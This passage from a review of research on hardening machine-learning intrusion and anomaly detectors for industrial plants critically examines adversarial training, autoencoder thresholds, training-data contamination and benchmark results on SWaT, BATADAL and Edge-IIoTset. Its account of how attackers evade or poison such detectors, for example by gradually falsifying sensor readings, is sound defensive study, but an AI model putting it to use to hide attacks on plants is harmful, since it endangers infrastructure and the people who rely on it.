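Dozens of features can't be plotted directly, so the researchers first compressed the data with principal component analysis, which replaces many features with a few combinations that preserve most of the variation. They then fitted the compressed data with logistic regression, a simple classifier with straight borders, and plotted its regions. Before retraining, the original MQTT messages were close to the border between "harmless" and "malicious upload", and the altered ones were deep on the wrong side. After retraining, both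 groups were on the harmless side. In the plot of all 15 types, the regions for password attacks and SQL injection had swapped places and changed shape, and port scans no longer had a region.

A neural network like this one computes all 15 scores from the same internal features. Adjusting those features so that altered messages score as harmless also shifts the scores of every other record. Most records keep their label because one type scores well above the rest. Where two types score almost equally, a slight shift can change the labels of thousands of records at once.

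That account is plausible, but the plots are weak evidence for it because they show the logistic regression's borders, not the detector's. The plot from before retraining has no region for man-in-the-middle attacks, although DCNNBiLSTM recognised all 72 of them at the time. It also puts the original MQTT messages near a border, but the detector labelled them with 100% confidence.

The detector could hardly tell password attacks from SQL injections before or after retraining. Retraining mainly changed the name it used by default. Before retraining, it labelled 7,761 of the 9,987 password attacks as SQL injection. Afterwards, it named most password attacks correctly but labelled about 73% of the SQL injections as password attacks. Of the 20,152 records of both types, it named about 10,750 correctly before retraining and about 10,820 after, close to what random guessing between two types of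 similar size would achieve.

Port scans are different because no gain on another attack type offset their loss. The detector labelled about half of them as TCP floods before retraining, and 3,990 of the 3,995 afterwards. It already recognised all the real TCP floods, so retraining could not help it catch more. Ahsan and Liu point out that rarity can't fully explain the loss, since the retrained detector still recognised four types with fewer records.

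The available features may matter more. CNN-LSTM-GRU, which still recognised port scans, uses the destination port of each packet, while the two detectors that stopped recognising them don't. Other work on Edge-IIoTset also shows that the confusion is avoidable. A random forest in *LLM-based Multi-class Attack Analysis and Mitigation Framework in IoT/IIoT Networks* (2025) reached an F1 of 0.99 for port scans and 0.83 for both SQL injection and password attacks. *NetTiSA* (2023), which uses features of whole connections instead of single packets, reports correctly classifying 3,551 of 3,553 port scans and 12,259 of 12,261 password attacks. So the heavy losses may be specific to detectors that already separated these types poorly.

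Research on images fits this reading. In *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020), an adversarially trained classifier got 15.5% of unaltered pictures wrong on average, but 32.8% of the cats and 6.1% of the cars. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) attributes such gaps partly to classes that share features.

It is less certain that the altered messages caused the damage. Two neural networks trained on the same data can differ because training starts from random values, and one would expect them to differ on a group of near-ties. Ahsan and Liu do not report the obvious control, which is to retrain each detector on the original data alone. The amount of altered data also made little difference. DCNNBiLSTM's recall for port scans was zero with both 4,151 and 20,754 altered messages, and its recall for SQL injection stayed between 19% and 22%. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation,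 since all six retrained versions of the two affected detectors stopped detecting port scans. But some other difference between the original training and the retraining could have caused the losses. The baseline is also in some doubt, because the paper gives DCNNBiLSTM an accuracy of 99.64% in an initial check and 95% in the comparison with the retrained versions, without explaining the gap.

### Does the wrong name matter?

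An operator who only needs an alarm might not mind these errors, because a port scan labelled as a TCP flood still raises one. In the table, precision for harmless records also rounds to 100%, so the retrained DCNNBiLSTM can have labelled at most about 1,370 of the 109,135 attack records as harmless. At least 98.7% of the attack records therefore raised an alarm, though Galal's finding casts doubt on whether that would hold outside this dataset.

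Staff need the correct attack type to choose the right response. Port scanning often comes before a targeted attack, so a correct label gives them a chance to act early. An analyst who gets a flood warning instead will check whether a server is overloaded, find that it isn't, and may well close the case as a false alarm. Repeated password guessing calls for locking accounts, while SQL injection calls for fixing the application that accepted the input. After retraining, only 44% of the records that DCNNBiLSTM labelled as password attacks were password attacks. Wrong labels would do more harm in a plant where software chooses the response.

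An operator who doesn't need to know the type of attack could merge the 14 attack types into one and judge the detector only on whether it raises an alarm. The losses for port scans and SQL injection would then mostly disappear. The operator would still need to compare false positive and detection rates before and after hardening, using data without the formatting flaw and more decimal places than the paper gives.

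Even a clean repeat on Edge-IIoTset would cover only one laboratory network. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) notes that Ferrag and colleagues tested their classifiers only on held-out parts of the same dataset. Ahsan and Liu also measured the losses on clean data there. The larger Edge-IIoTset file also contains hardly any traffic in the industrial protocol Modbus. Galal found a non-zero Modbus transaction number in only 150 of its 2,219,201 records. He rebuilt the dataset from the raw recordings and left Modbus traffic out of training. A random forest that had separated normal traffic from attacks almost perfectly then did no better than chance on a test that included Modbus.

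## Anomaly detectors that learn only normal operation

Anthi and colleagues, and Ahsan and Liu, hardened classifiers, which learn from labelled attacks. Anomaly detectors learn only from normal operation, which changes how designers can harden them and what drawbacks hardening may have. A detector trained not to flag small changes in its readings may also fail to flag small attacks. Normal operation also changes over the years, so the owner has to keep retraining the detector, which gives an attacker a chance to corrupt the training data.

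### How an autoencoder raises an alarm

An autoencoder is a neural network in two halves. The encoder compresses a record of plant readings into a shorter list of numbers, and the decoder tries to rebuild the record from that list. The list is too short to hold everything, so training favours the regularities of normal data, such as the physical link between a tank's level and its flows. The detector then compares each new record x with its rebuilt version:

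reconstruction error = ‖x − D(E(x))‖

E is the encoder, D is the decoder, and the double bars denote the distance between two records. The detector raises an alarm if the error exceeds a threshold. If an attacker reports a steady level while the tank drains, the network should rebuild a falling level, and the mismatch produces a large error.

Detecting attacks by reconstruction error works only if attacks are harder to reconstruct than normal data. *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) describes this assumption as the basis of all such methods. It may not hold, because a network that compresses normal readings well may also compress some attacks well.

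Detectors that learn only normal operation often still need attack data to set the threshold. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Anomaly Detection-Based IDS in OT Environments* (2024), Flatscher, Stojanović and Özdenizci trained an autoencoder on a simulated year of attack-free operation in a water distribution network. They then chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score, which they could only calculate with labelled attacks.

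### Hardening without attack labels

An autoencoder has no attacks in its training data, so adversarial training can only use altered normal records. Flatscher and colleagues trained one version with this loss:

loss = ‖x − D(E(x\*))‖² + λ ‖E(x\*) − E(x)‖²

Here x is a normal record and x\* is a slightly altered copy. The first term rewards the network for rebuilding x from x\*. The second, weighted by λ, rewards it for compressing both to nearly the same list. The method comes from *ARAE* (2020), which searches for the small alteration that changes the compressed list most. *ARAE* argues that an encoder trained this way keeps only what is characteristic of normal data, so hardening could even improve detection.

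Sensitivity-based training replaces that search with random noise, which makes it much cheaper:

loss = ‖x − D(E(x))‖ + γ ‖E(x) − E(x + noise)‖

Both methods train the network to ignore small departures from normal, and smoothing the readings beforehand has the same effect. In a plant, a small departure may be an attack. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) lists a SWaT attack that raises a reported water level by one millimetre per second, which can drain the real tank and damage a pump. A classifier could learn from labelled examples that this change matters, but an autoencoder has no such examples to learn from.

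### From 51 altered features down to one

Flatscher and colleagues compared the original autoencoder with an adversarially trained version and a sensitivity-trained one. They altered the 407 attack records in a test set of 2,089, trying to push each record's error below the threshold. Their attacker knows the whole network and can change readings by any amount, but controls only some of the features. For each record, they picked the features that most influenced the result.

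The table gives the share of attack records that the attacker could not disguise, and then the average alteration divided by the number of features.

| Features controlled | Not disguised: original | Adversarial | Sensitivity | Alteration: original | Adversarial | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 (100%) | 22.7% | 18.3% | 22.0% | 0.0123 | 0.0215 | 0.0087 |
| 37 (75%) | 24.7% | 18.8% | 21.5% | 0.0114 | 0.0082 | 0.0097 |
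| 25 (50%) | 26.7% | 22.5% | 25.7% | 0.0069 | 0.0107 | 0.0104 |
| 13 (25%) | 42.1% | 44.3% | 39.1% | 0.0018 | 0.0210 | 0.0022 |
| 1 (2%) | 60.9% | 58.2% | 61.3% | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

No version is best throughout. According to the paper's text, adversarial training required the largest alterations "across the board", but the table shows that it required the smallest with 37 features and with one feature. At four of the five levels, more attacks could also be disguised after adversarial training than with the original version.

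With all 51 features, adversarial training nearly doubled the average alteration but let the attacker disguise about 18 more records than the original detector did. Both can be true if the average covers only disguised records, as the definition suggests. If the extra records needed alterations around 15 times the original average, they would account for the whole increase. The higher average would then come from attacks that the original detector still caught, so it is a poor reason to prefer the hardened version.

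On unaltered data, the F1 scores were 0.668 for the original detector, 0.678 after adversarial training and 0.656 after sensitivity-based training. Flatscher and colleagues attribute these differences to chance, which seems fair with one score per version. They give no false positive rates, but the last row of the table allows a rough estimate. An attacker with one feature needed almost no alteration, so most of the records counted as disguised there must be ones the detector missed anyway. That implies detection rates on unaltered data of about 61%, 58% and 61%. Together with the F1 scores, these imply false positive rates of about 5%, 3% and 6%, or roughly 87, 55 and 104 false alarms in three months of hourly records.

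If the estimate is right, the adversarially trained version raises fewer false alarms than the original but misses slightly more attacks. Raising the original's threshold might have had the same effect.

The experiment is also a weak test of whether tolerance hides small attacks, at least for sensitivity-based training. The noise in training had an overall size of about 0.0001, while the average alteration that disguised an attack from the original detector, with all features available, was about 0.6. Training a network to ignore such tiny changes has little effect on its ability to detect small attacks or resist disguised ones.

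### An autoencoder meant to improve both

*Robustness of Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Under Adversarial Impact* (Goodge, Hooi and colleagues, 2020) makes the best case that the trade-off is avoidable. Its approximate projection autoencoder adds two steps to an already trained network.

The first step addresses the instability of ordinary autoencoders, whose output can change a lot when the input changes slightly. An ideal detector would instead return the record closest to the input among all those the decoder can produce. The reconstruction error would then be the distance from the input to a fixed set of records, and that distance can't change by more than the input moves:

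|error(y) − error(x)| ≤ ‖y − x‖

To see why, let p be the decoder output closest to x. The error of y is at most the distance from y to p, which is at most the distance from y to x plus the error of x. The same holds with x and y swapped. So if the threshold is 0.2 and an attack record has an error of 1.0, the attacker has to alter the record by at least 0.8 to hide it. Finding the closest output exactly isn't feasible, so the detector approximates it by starting from the encoder's compressed list and adjusting the list in small steps that bring the reconstruction closer to the input.

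The second step divides each feature's error by a typical error for that feature. Without it, a few features that the network always reconstructs badly could dominate the score.

Goodge and colleagues tested the design on recordings from SWaT and from WADI, a scaled-down water distribution network in Singapore. They argue that the two steps together make the detector more accurate on unaltered data and harder to fool. If so, hardening a detector need not make it less accurate on unaltered data, at least when the original detector has room for improvement.

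But reweighting the features improves detection without necessarily adding robustness, and the owner of an unhardened detector could do it too. A fair comparison would test a reweighted autoencoder with and without the projection step. Otherwise, if the projection step reduces performance on clean data, the gain from reweighting could hide the loss.

The bound also limits how well the ideal detector can catch small attacks. Suppose a normal record has an error of 0.05 and the threshold is again 0.2. An attack that moves the record by less than 0.15 cannot trigger an alarm, whereas an unstable network might have amplified the change enough to trigger one. Tests on SWaT are unlikely to reveal this loss because most of its sensor attacks are large. In an example from Kravchik and Shabtai, a water-level reading reaches 1.814 on a scale where the training data peaks at 1.0. A test with attacks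 of graded sizes would show how much sensitivity the detector loses because of the projection.

There is a computing cost as well, because the projection step repeats its search for every record in operation.

### A separate check for altered readings

In *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021) left the anomaly detector unchanged and trained a second model to look for tampering. The anomaly detector is a neural network that predicts the next plant state from the preceding readings (12 seconds of readings for SWaT). It adds up each sensor's prediction errors over time and raises an alarm when any sensor's total crosses a limit.

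On unaltered data, the detector had an accuracy of 89.4% on SWaT and 71.4% on WADI. The precision and recall that Jia and colleagues report imply false positive rates of about 5% and 28%, so it performed poorly on WADI even without an attack. An attacker who knew the network and changed every SWaT sensor reading by 1% lowered the accuracy to 52.4%. Changing the sensor readings by 10% and also changing actuator states lowered it to 28.8%.

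SWaT also has fixed engineering rules, such as one that requires the inlet valve to be open 12 seconds after the tank level drops to 500 mm. These rules caught 88% of the altered data before Jia and colleagues let the attacker adjust the reported actuator states to satisfy them. The anomaly detector's accuracy on that data was 39.6%.

Jia and colleagues trained two separate classifiers, a neural network and a random forest, to tell original data from altered data, although their abstract describes the mitigation as training the detectors on adversarial samples. Half of their training and test data were altered. On SWaT, a random forest trained on 1% sensor changes recognised all four kinds of alteration with 99% accuracy. One trained on 10% sensor changes failed on 1% changes, with 50% accuracy and an F1 of zero. The neural network generalised less well. On WADI, the random forest scored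 at least 99% in every combination.

The anomaly detector performs as before on clean data because it was not retrained. But an operator would receive alarms from both models, and Jia and colleagues report no false positive rate for the second model or for the pair. An accuracy of 99% on a half-and-half mix is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 2%. SWaT produces one record per second, so a 2% rate would wrongly flag about 1,700 records per day in a plant where nobody is altering anything. Where the random forest failed, its scores imply that it flagged almost nothing, so it would have added hardly any false alarms and no protection.

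### Why retraining is a dilemma

All these detectors assume that their training data show only normal operation. This assumption weakens over time as pumps wear out, staff replace devices and change settings, and water demand varies with the seasons. Researchers call such gradual change concept drift. A detector trained on last year's data reconstructs this year's readings less accurately and raises more false alarms.

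Retraining on recent data brings the false alarms back down, but it also changes the baseline that the detector treats as normal. An attacker who controls a sensor supplies some of that data and, by falsifying it gradually, may shift the baseline until the intended attack no longer stands out.

The obvious safeguard is to retrain only on data that raised no alarm. Kravchik and Shabtai assume this policy and call it reasonable because drift is gradual. But some legitimate changes are sudden. Suppose a plant flushes a bypass line twice a year. The first flush raises an alarm, so this rule keeps it out of the training data, and every later flush raises an alarm too. A looser rule would admit the flush, but also more manipulated data. The owner can have someone review the rejected records by hand, but that takes the staff time that retraining was supposed to save.

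### Attack records mixed into the training data

Attack records can also enter the training data by accident, for example when someone merges archives without marking the period of an intrusion. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (August 2026), Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues measured the effect on 11 detectors. They added SWaT attack records equal to 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the normal training data. In one series they chose the records at random, and in another they chose those closest to the average normal record. In a third they added noise to normal records instead, which made little difference at the one noise level they tried. The test data were always uncontaminated.

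| Detector | Basis of its score | Clean F1 | Lowest F1 after contamination | Attack records missed without contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | reconstruction of 30 consecutive records | 0.88 | 0.44 | 20% |
| Local outlier factor | density of nearby training records | 0.88 | 0.22 | 14% |
| Angle-based detection | angles to nearby training records | 0.87 | 0.20 | 20% |
| Autoencoder | reconstruction of one record | 0.87 | 0.57 | 20% |
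| Nearest neighbours | distance to the fifth-nearest training record | 0.85 | 0.20 | 23% |
| One-class support vector machine | boundary around the training data | 0.81 | 0.75 | 29% |
| Principal component analysis | reconstruction from a few linear combinations | 0.81 | 0.77 | 31% |
| Histogram method | how unusual each feature is by itself | 0.77 | 0.76 | 34% |
| Cluster-based outlier factor | distance to clusters of training records | 0.75 | 0.57 | 39% |
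| Isolation forest | how quickly random splits isolate a record | 0.73 | 0.73 | 42% |
| Minimum covariance determinant | distance from a trimmed centre | 0.73 | 0.60 | 32% |

The five detectors with the best clean scores lost the most. Randomly chosen attack records amounting to 1% of the normal data cut the LSTM autoencoder's F1 from 0.88 to 0.44 and the nearest-neighbour detector's from 0.85 to about 0.34. The plain autoencoder declined gradually and reached its lowest score at 10%. *Robust Anomaly Detection in Images using Adversarial Autoencoders* (2019) offers a possible reason why a few anomalies can affect an autoencoder so much. Once the network reconstructs normal data well, those data produce only small corrections, so the remaining anomalies disproportionately influence further training.

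An owner could therefore harden a system against contamination by choosing principal component analysis over an autoencoder. That lowers clean F1 by about five points, because principal component analysis misses more attacks, not because it raises more false alarms. The published scores imply that it wrongly flags roughly 0.1% of harmless records and the autoencoder 0.6%, or about 100 and 500 records per day of normal operation. Because the two detectors have different operating points, the five-point difference cannot be attributed to robustness alone.

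Some of the damage probably comes from the design of the test. For all but the LSTM autoencoder, Ozbek and colleagues split the records at random, so the injected records come from the same attacks as the test records. An injection of 1% is about 2,770 records, or one for every 20 seconds of recorded attack. Plant readings often change little in that time, so many attack records in the test set may closely resemble injected ones, which is especially hard on detectors that compare a record with its nearest neighbours. For the LSTM autoencoder, the injected records can come from the test period itself. A plant whose training data included one past intrusion might still detect a different attack.

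Ozbek and colleagues reset each detector's threshold on clean, labelled data after contamination. This favours the detectors, because an owner whose archive is corrupted may have no such data.

### What screening prevents, and what it may cost

Kravchik and Shabtai found autoencoders much harder to corrupt. Their attacker knows everything about the detector and falsifies sensor readings before they reach the controller or the detector. Each stretch of false readings must get past the current detector before it can enter the training data. The corruption succeeds only if the detector then raises no alarm on either the final attack or normal data.

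Researchers tried to hide ten SWaT attacks from a small autoencoder by corrupting its training data. The autoencoder modelled the attacked sensor and one related signal, such as a tank's level and its inflow. They could not hide any of the attacks at their recorded size, but four got through when they shrank the attacks. One of the four needed no corruption because its error was already below the detection threshold of 0.2, and lowering the threshold to 0.1 stopped it. Adding two more related signals to the model stopped the other three. In tests with artificial signals, the amount of corrupted data needed grew roughly in proportion to the training set, so owners with long records are harder to attack this way.

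Screening probably explains part of the contrast with Ozbek and colleagues, who put whole attack records straight into the training data. The physical links between sensors matter too. But the studies use different detectors and measures of success, so the contrast doesn't show how much screening contributes.

Kravchik and Shabtai also left out five other attacks on sensors, because those sensors behaved differently in the training and attack recordings and the autoencoder modelled them very poorly. The reassuring result therefore comes from the plant's more stable sensors. An owner would most need to retrain the detector for sensors like the excluded ones, and a screen based on alarms would reject the most legitimate data from them.

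The remedies may have drawbacks that the study did not measure. A lower threshold makes the screen stricter, but it raises more false alarms in daily operation and excludes more of the rare but legitimate states from retraining. Kravchik and Shabtai give no false positive rates for the two thresholds or for the larger models.

Other researchers try to make training tolerate contamination, so that the owner can screen the data less strictly. Babaei, Chen and Maul (2019), in *AEGR*, change how a network autoencoder learns to limit the influence of anomalies in its training data. *Robust Anomaly Detection in Images using Adversarial Autoencoders* suggests identifying anomalies during training. But an algorithm that treats poorly reconstructed records as suspect will also treat the twice-yearly flush as suspect, unless someone who knows the plant labels it as normal.

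## Fourteen detectors tested on one benchmark

Each of the hardening studies so far used its own data and its own attacker, which makes their results hard to compare. *FEVA-ICS* (Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues, 2026) put fourteen detectors through the same test. Two of them are hardened versions of others in the set, retrained on adversarial examples. Almost every detector failed under attack, including the most accurate one. The two hardened detectors provide limited evidence of hardening's drawbacks, because one has published scores that contradict each other and the other has exactly the same scores on clean data as its unhardened version.

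### What the attacker could alter

Ten detectors were tested on the SWaT recording with attacks, which has 449,920 records at one per second, 12% of them from attacks. The other four were tested on BATADAL, which began as a competition. According to WaterFutures' *BATADAL (BATtle of the Attack Detection ALgorithms)*, the readings come from a simulation of C-Town, a medium-sized water distribution network. Ghosh and colleagues used 4,178 BATADAL records, about 10% of them from attacks. The record count matches the competition's six-month dataset at one record per hour.

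The attacker can alter sensor readings but not the on/off states of pumps and valves. In SWaT, 25 of the 51 columns are sensors, according to the instrument list in *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017). Each sensor's readings can move by at most 1% of the range they span, must stay physically valid and can't jump abruptly from one record to the next. Sensors that normally rise and fall together must still do so. The attacker doesn't know what kind of model the detector uses, but can submit data and see whether it triggers an alarm.

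This attacker tries to make attacks pass as normal and to make harmless records raise alarms, as in Ahsan and Liu's study. The test alters both kinds of record, so a robust accuracy of zero means that the detector missed every attack record and flagged every harmless one.

Ghosh and colleagues report accuracy, precision and recall, but not the false positive rate. It follows from the accuracy, the detection rate and the base rate b:

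false positive rate = 1 − (accuracy − b × detection rate) / (1 − b)

The table gives percentages on clean data and then under attack, with the false positive rates calculated this way.

| Detector | Dataset | Accuracy | Attack records detected | Harmless records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | SWaT | 99.7 → 0 | 99 → 0 | 0.2 → 100 |
| Random forest | SWaT | 98.5 → 0 | 98 → 0 | 1 → 100 |
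| Network with smoothing filter | SWaT | 97.8 → 67.4 | 85 → 98 | 0.5 → 37 |
| One-class support vector machine | SWaT | 96.0 → 12.4 | 69 → 0 | 0.3 → 86 |
| Support vector machine | SWaT | 96.0 → 12.1 | 85 → 100 | 3 → 100 |
| Deep neural network | SWaT | 91.4 → 0.6 | 70 → 0 | 6 → 99 |
| Decision tree | SWaT | 84.7 → 0 | 93 → 0 | 17 → 100 |
| Naive Bayes | SWaT | 84.4 → 50.2 | 85 → 0 | 16 → 43 |
| Naive Bayes, hardened | SWaT | 84.4 → 0 | 85 → 0 | 16 → 100 |
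| LSTM autoencoder | SWaT | 81.6 → 0 | 80 → 0 | unclear → 100 |
| Nearest neighbours | BATADAL | 78.0 → 3.8 | 55 → 37 | 19 → 100 |
| Kernel regression | BATADAL | 70.2 → 0.1 | 63 → 0 | 29 → 100 |
| Decision tree | BATADAL | 68.3 → 0.2 | 51 → 0 | 30 → 100 |
| Decision tree, hardened | BATADAL | 67.1 → 26.3 | 59 → 37 | unclear → 75 |

Two entries are unclear because the printed clean scores don't fit together. For the hardened tree, this affects the main result.

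### The decision tree before and after hardening

The BATADAL decision tree appears at first to show a trade-off. Hardening raised its robust accuracy from 0.002 to 0.263, but its clean accuracy fell from 0.683 to 0.671 and its precision from 0.165 to 0.118. The number of false alarms per true alarm is (1 − precision) / precision, so it rose from about 5 to about 7.5. If so, a drop of about one percentage point in clean accuracy would have come with about 50% more false alarms per true alarm.

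But a detector with 67.1% accuracy and a 59% detection rate on data with 10.4% attacks must have a precision of about 0.18, which is higher than the plain tree's. The clean scores of the other three BATADAL detectors are consistent with 10.4% attacks, as are the hardened tree's scores under attack. One of the hardened tree's three clean scores is therefore probably wrong, and how much performance the tree lost to hardening depends on which one.

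| | Attack records detected | Harmless records flagged | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tree | 51% | 30% | 5.1 |
| Hardened, if the precision is wrong | 59% | 32% | 4.7 |
| Hardened, if the detection rate is wrong | 33% | 29% | 7.5 |
| Hardened, if the accuracy is wrong | 59% | 51% | 7.5 |

All three scores could also be right if Ghosh and colleagues tested the hardened tree on different clean data, in which only about 6.8% of the samples were attacks. The tree's detection and false positive rates would then be the same as in the second row, and its precision would have fallen only because attacks were rarer.

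So the rise from 5 to 7.5 is doubtful, and hardening may even have made the tree slightly better on clean data. The evidence for that gain is also weak, because eight percentage points of detection are only about 36 records. Each record covers an hour, so one attack lasting a day and a half could account for all of them. WaterFutures also notes that some attacks in the six-month dataset have only approximate labels, so some alarms counted as false may have been real detections.

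With hourly records, a false positive rate of 30% means about seven false alarms per day of normal operation, and 51% means about twelve. The smoothing network's rate is only 0.5%, but because SWaT has one record per second, that means about 460 false alarms per day.

The gain in robustness is less useful than it looks. Under attack, the hardened tree catches 37% of the attack records but also flags 75% of the harmless ones. Only 5% of its alarms are real, about half the share of attacks in the data, so a record it flags is less likely to be an attack than one picked at random. A detector that never raised an alarm would have had 89.6% accuracy, higher than either tree achieved even on clean data.

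### Identical clean scores for naive Bayes

Naive Bayes treats each feature as separate evidence for or against an attack and multiplies the probabilities. The plain and hardened versions have the same clean accuracy, precision and recall to the last printed digit, so on a recording of this size their numbers of correct labels can differ by at most about 45. However, robust accuracy fell from 0.50 in the plain version to 0 in the hardened one.

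Ghosh and colleagues don't explain this. They list the two hardened detectors as adversarially trained but don't say how many altered records went into the training data, how large the alterations were or what kind of attack produced them. Training on a different kind of attack from the one used in the test could explain the poor protection, but not why the hardened version did worse than the plain one or why retraining didn't change the scores on clean data. The identical clean scores might be a copying error.

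The plain version had little robustness to begin with. It already missed every altered attack, and its score of 0.50 came entirely from harmless records that the attacker failed to turn into false alarms. The false positive rate under attack rose from 43% to 100%.

Hardening did not noticeably slow either detector. The whole evaluation took 35 seconds for the hardened tree and 34 for the plain one, and the hardened naive Bayes finished a little sooner than the plain version.

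### Robustness that consists of flagging everything

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that only the support vector machine and the network with a smoothing filter retained some robustness. Under attack, the support vector machine has a recall of 1, but its precision and accuracy are both 0.1214. *SRLR* (2025), a study of attacks on controllers, gives the share of attack records in the same recording as 12.14%. The scores match that share because the detector flagged every record, so its recall doesn't show that it can distinguish attacks from normal operation.

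Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the support vector machine may have overfitted, meaning that it learned its training data too specifically and so responds less to small changes. That could explain why its output stopped varying, but it is a poor reason to call the detector resilient. A detector stuck on "attack" usefully alerts the staff once. After that, its output doesn't show when an attack starts or which part of the plant it affects, and the staff would have to ignore the detector or switch it off.

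The reverse of this problem may affect another of the paper's results. Ghosh and colleagues ran altered data made for the SWaT decision tree through the convolutional network, and the success rate was only 0.1214. They read this as a sign that such attacks don't carry over well between detectors that read several records together and detectors that read one at a time. But the figure again equals the share of attack records. A network that missed every attack and raised no false alarms would produce the same figure, and for an attacker who wants to hide, that would be a complete success. The paper gives no breakdown that would show whether this happened.

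### Smoothing the readings

The other supposedly robust detector deserves a closer look because smoothing is a cheap way to harden a detector. Before the network sees a reading, a filter replaces it with a weighted average of 101 consecutive readings, a little under two minutes of SWaT data:

smoothed reading = w₀x₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀, with weights that add up to 1

Such an average largely cancels errors that vary randomly from one second to the next, but it keeps a steady shift. If all 101 readings are 1% too high, the smoothed reading is also 1% too high. The attacker in this benchmark had to avoid abrupt jumps, so the alterations were the kind that averaging removes least.

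Ghosh and colleagues say only that the filter "may dampen" the alterations. They didn't test the same network without the filter, so it's unclear whether the smoothing helped. Under attack, the detection rate rose from 85% to 98%, but the false positive rate rose from 0.5% to 37%, or from about 460 to 32,000 false alarms per day. Most of the detector's 67% accuracy comes from harmless records that it still classified correctly. It does better than the support vector machine because its alarms still carry some information (27% of them are real attacks, compared with 12% of all records), but it avoids missing attacks mostly by flagging too many harmless records.

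Results from other fields are mixed. In *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification* (2024), smoothing barely changed how large an alteration an attacker needed, while adding random noise increased it. *RoAd-RL* (2026) tested defences for software agents that learn by trial and error. On a simulated landing task, averaging over time raised the score under the hardest attack from 0.590 to 0.752, but in a second setting it raised the score only from 0.793 to 0.805. Rounding the inputs more coarsely in the second setting lowered the score to 0.547, so a filter that discards detail can do more harm than the attack. For image classifiers, *An Adaptive View of Adversarial Robustness from Test-time Smoothing Defense* (2019) found that stronger smoothing improves the defence up to a point and then weakens it.

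In a plant, smoothing also blurs short attacks and delays alarms. If all readings are weighted equally, a false reading that lasts ten seconds would shrink to about a tenth of its size. Tests on SWaT are unlikely to show this problem, because its attacks lasted from a few minutes to an hour, according to Goh and colleagues.

### High clean accuracy is no protection

The convolutional network labelled 99.7% of clean records correctly and none of the altered ones. Five SWaT detectors had a clean accuracy above 95%. When the records were altered, three of them caught no attacks, one flagged every record, and the smoothing network flagged more than a third of the harmless records. Clean accuracy measures the share of records on the right side of the decision boundary, but not how far they are from it. Here a shift of 1% was enough to move them across it.

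The weak detectors collapsed under attack along with the strong ones, so the benchmark gives no reason to accept a less accurate detector in the hope that it will be harder to fool.

The network's 99.7% may be inflated. The benchmark uses the 2015 SWaT data, which include only one recording with attacks. The classifiers probably trained on part of that recording, and Ghosh and colleagues don't describe how they separated training from test records.

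The benchmark paper cites Kravchik and Shabtai's *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2022) as the source of its convolutional network. Kravchik and Shabtai reported that their method was robust because an attacker could evade it only by giving up the intended physical effect. The benchmark result doesn't necessarily conflict with theirs. The benchmark's network processes single records and may differ considerably from the original method. Its attacker also alters recorded data, so nobody can check whether the altered attack would still have damaged the plant.

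### One attacker, and a very well-informed one

Attackers evade the detector much more successfully when they can query it. Ghosh and colleagues also tested attackers who prepared their alterations on a stand-in model. Against them, the random forest still detected about 71% of the attack records, and its accuracy was between 45% and 71%, depending on the method. Against the attacker with queries, both figures were zero. The two kinds of attacker also had different limits on the size of their alterations, so the queries may not explain the whole gap.

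On SWaT, the querying attacker needs roughly 25 queries for each minute of data. In a working plant, many of those queries would raise alarms, which could expose the attacker. An attacker with a copy of the detector could run them elsewhere unnoticed, but that requires more than access to a few sensors. The attacker also sees each stretch of readings in full before altering it, which is impossible with live data. Ghosh and colleagues use correlations in the data to approximate the physical links between sensors. Unlike Jia and colleagues, they didn't add a separate check based on engineering rules.

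The querying attacker's limit was 1% throughout, so the results can't show whether a hardened detector that fails at 1% would hold at 0.1%. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026), which concerns equipment for particle accelerators, reports robust accuracy at three sizes of alteration. It also counts an altered input as a success for the attacker only after confirming that the underlying signal stays within the limits. Testing at several sizes can take a long time, though. The evaluation took about 60 hours for the support vector machine alone.

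Both datasets are public test beds, and neither contains many attacks. The 54,584 attack records in SWaT come from only 36 attacks, or 41 according to *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, the dataset page of SUTD, the university that runs the plant. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) gives a reason for caution in applying such scores to other plants. Blakely compared eleven detectors on a simulated chemical process and on a real facility that circulates liquid sodium, each held to a false positive rate of 0.1%. On the simulator, the classical detectors caught every instance of six of the seven disturbances at the second of four severity levels. On the real facility, detection rates fell unevenly, and the neural networks had the lowest rates.

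The main gap in the evidence on hardening is the choice of detectors to harden. Naive Bayes and the BATADAL tree were both less accurate on clean data than software that never raises an alarm. Hardening might reduce clean accuracy far more in the random forest or the convolutional network, which are more accurate to begin with. Ghosh and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers could retrain those two detectors and report the false positive rates directly.

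## Cleaning inputs and combining detectors instead of retraining

Retraining can change a detector in unexpected ways, as when Ahsan and Liu's main detector stopped recognising port scans. The owner can avoid that risk by leaving the trained detector unchanged and either cleaning its input data or running other detectors beside it. Both methods have drawbacks in daily operation, even when no one is attacking.

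### Burying an alteration in noise

A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to remove noise. Its designers add random noise to ordinary records in many small steps and train the network to undo each step. After some number of steps, a record x has become

noisy record = √a × x + √(1 − a) × random noise

where the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and a starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the steps add up. Merzouk, Beurier and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification for Intrusion Detection*, put such a model in front of an intrusion detector. It adds noise to each incoming record for a chosen number of steps, removes it in as many steps and passes the result to the detector.

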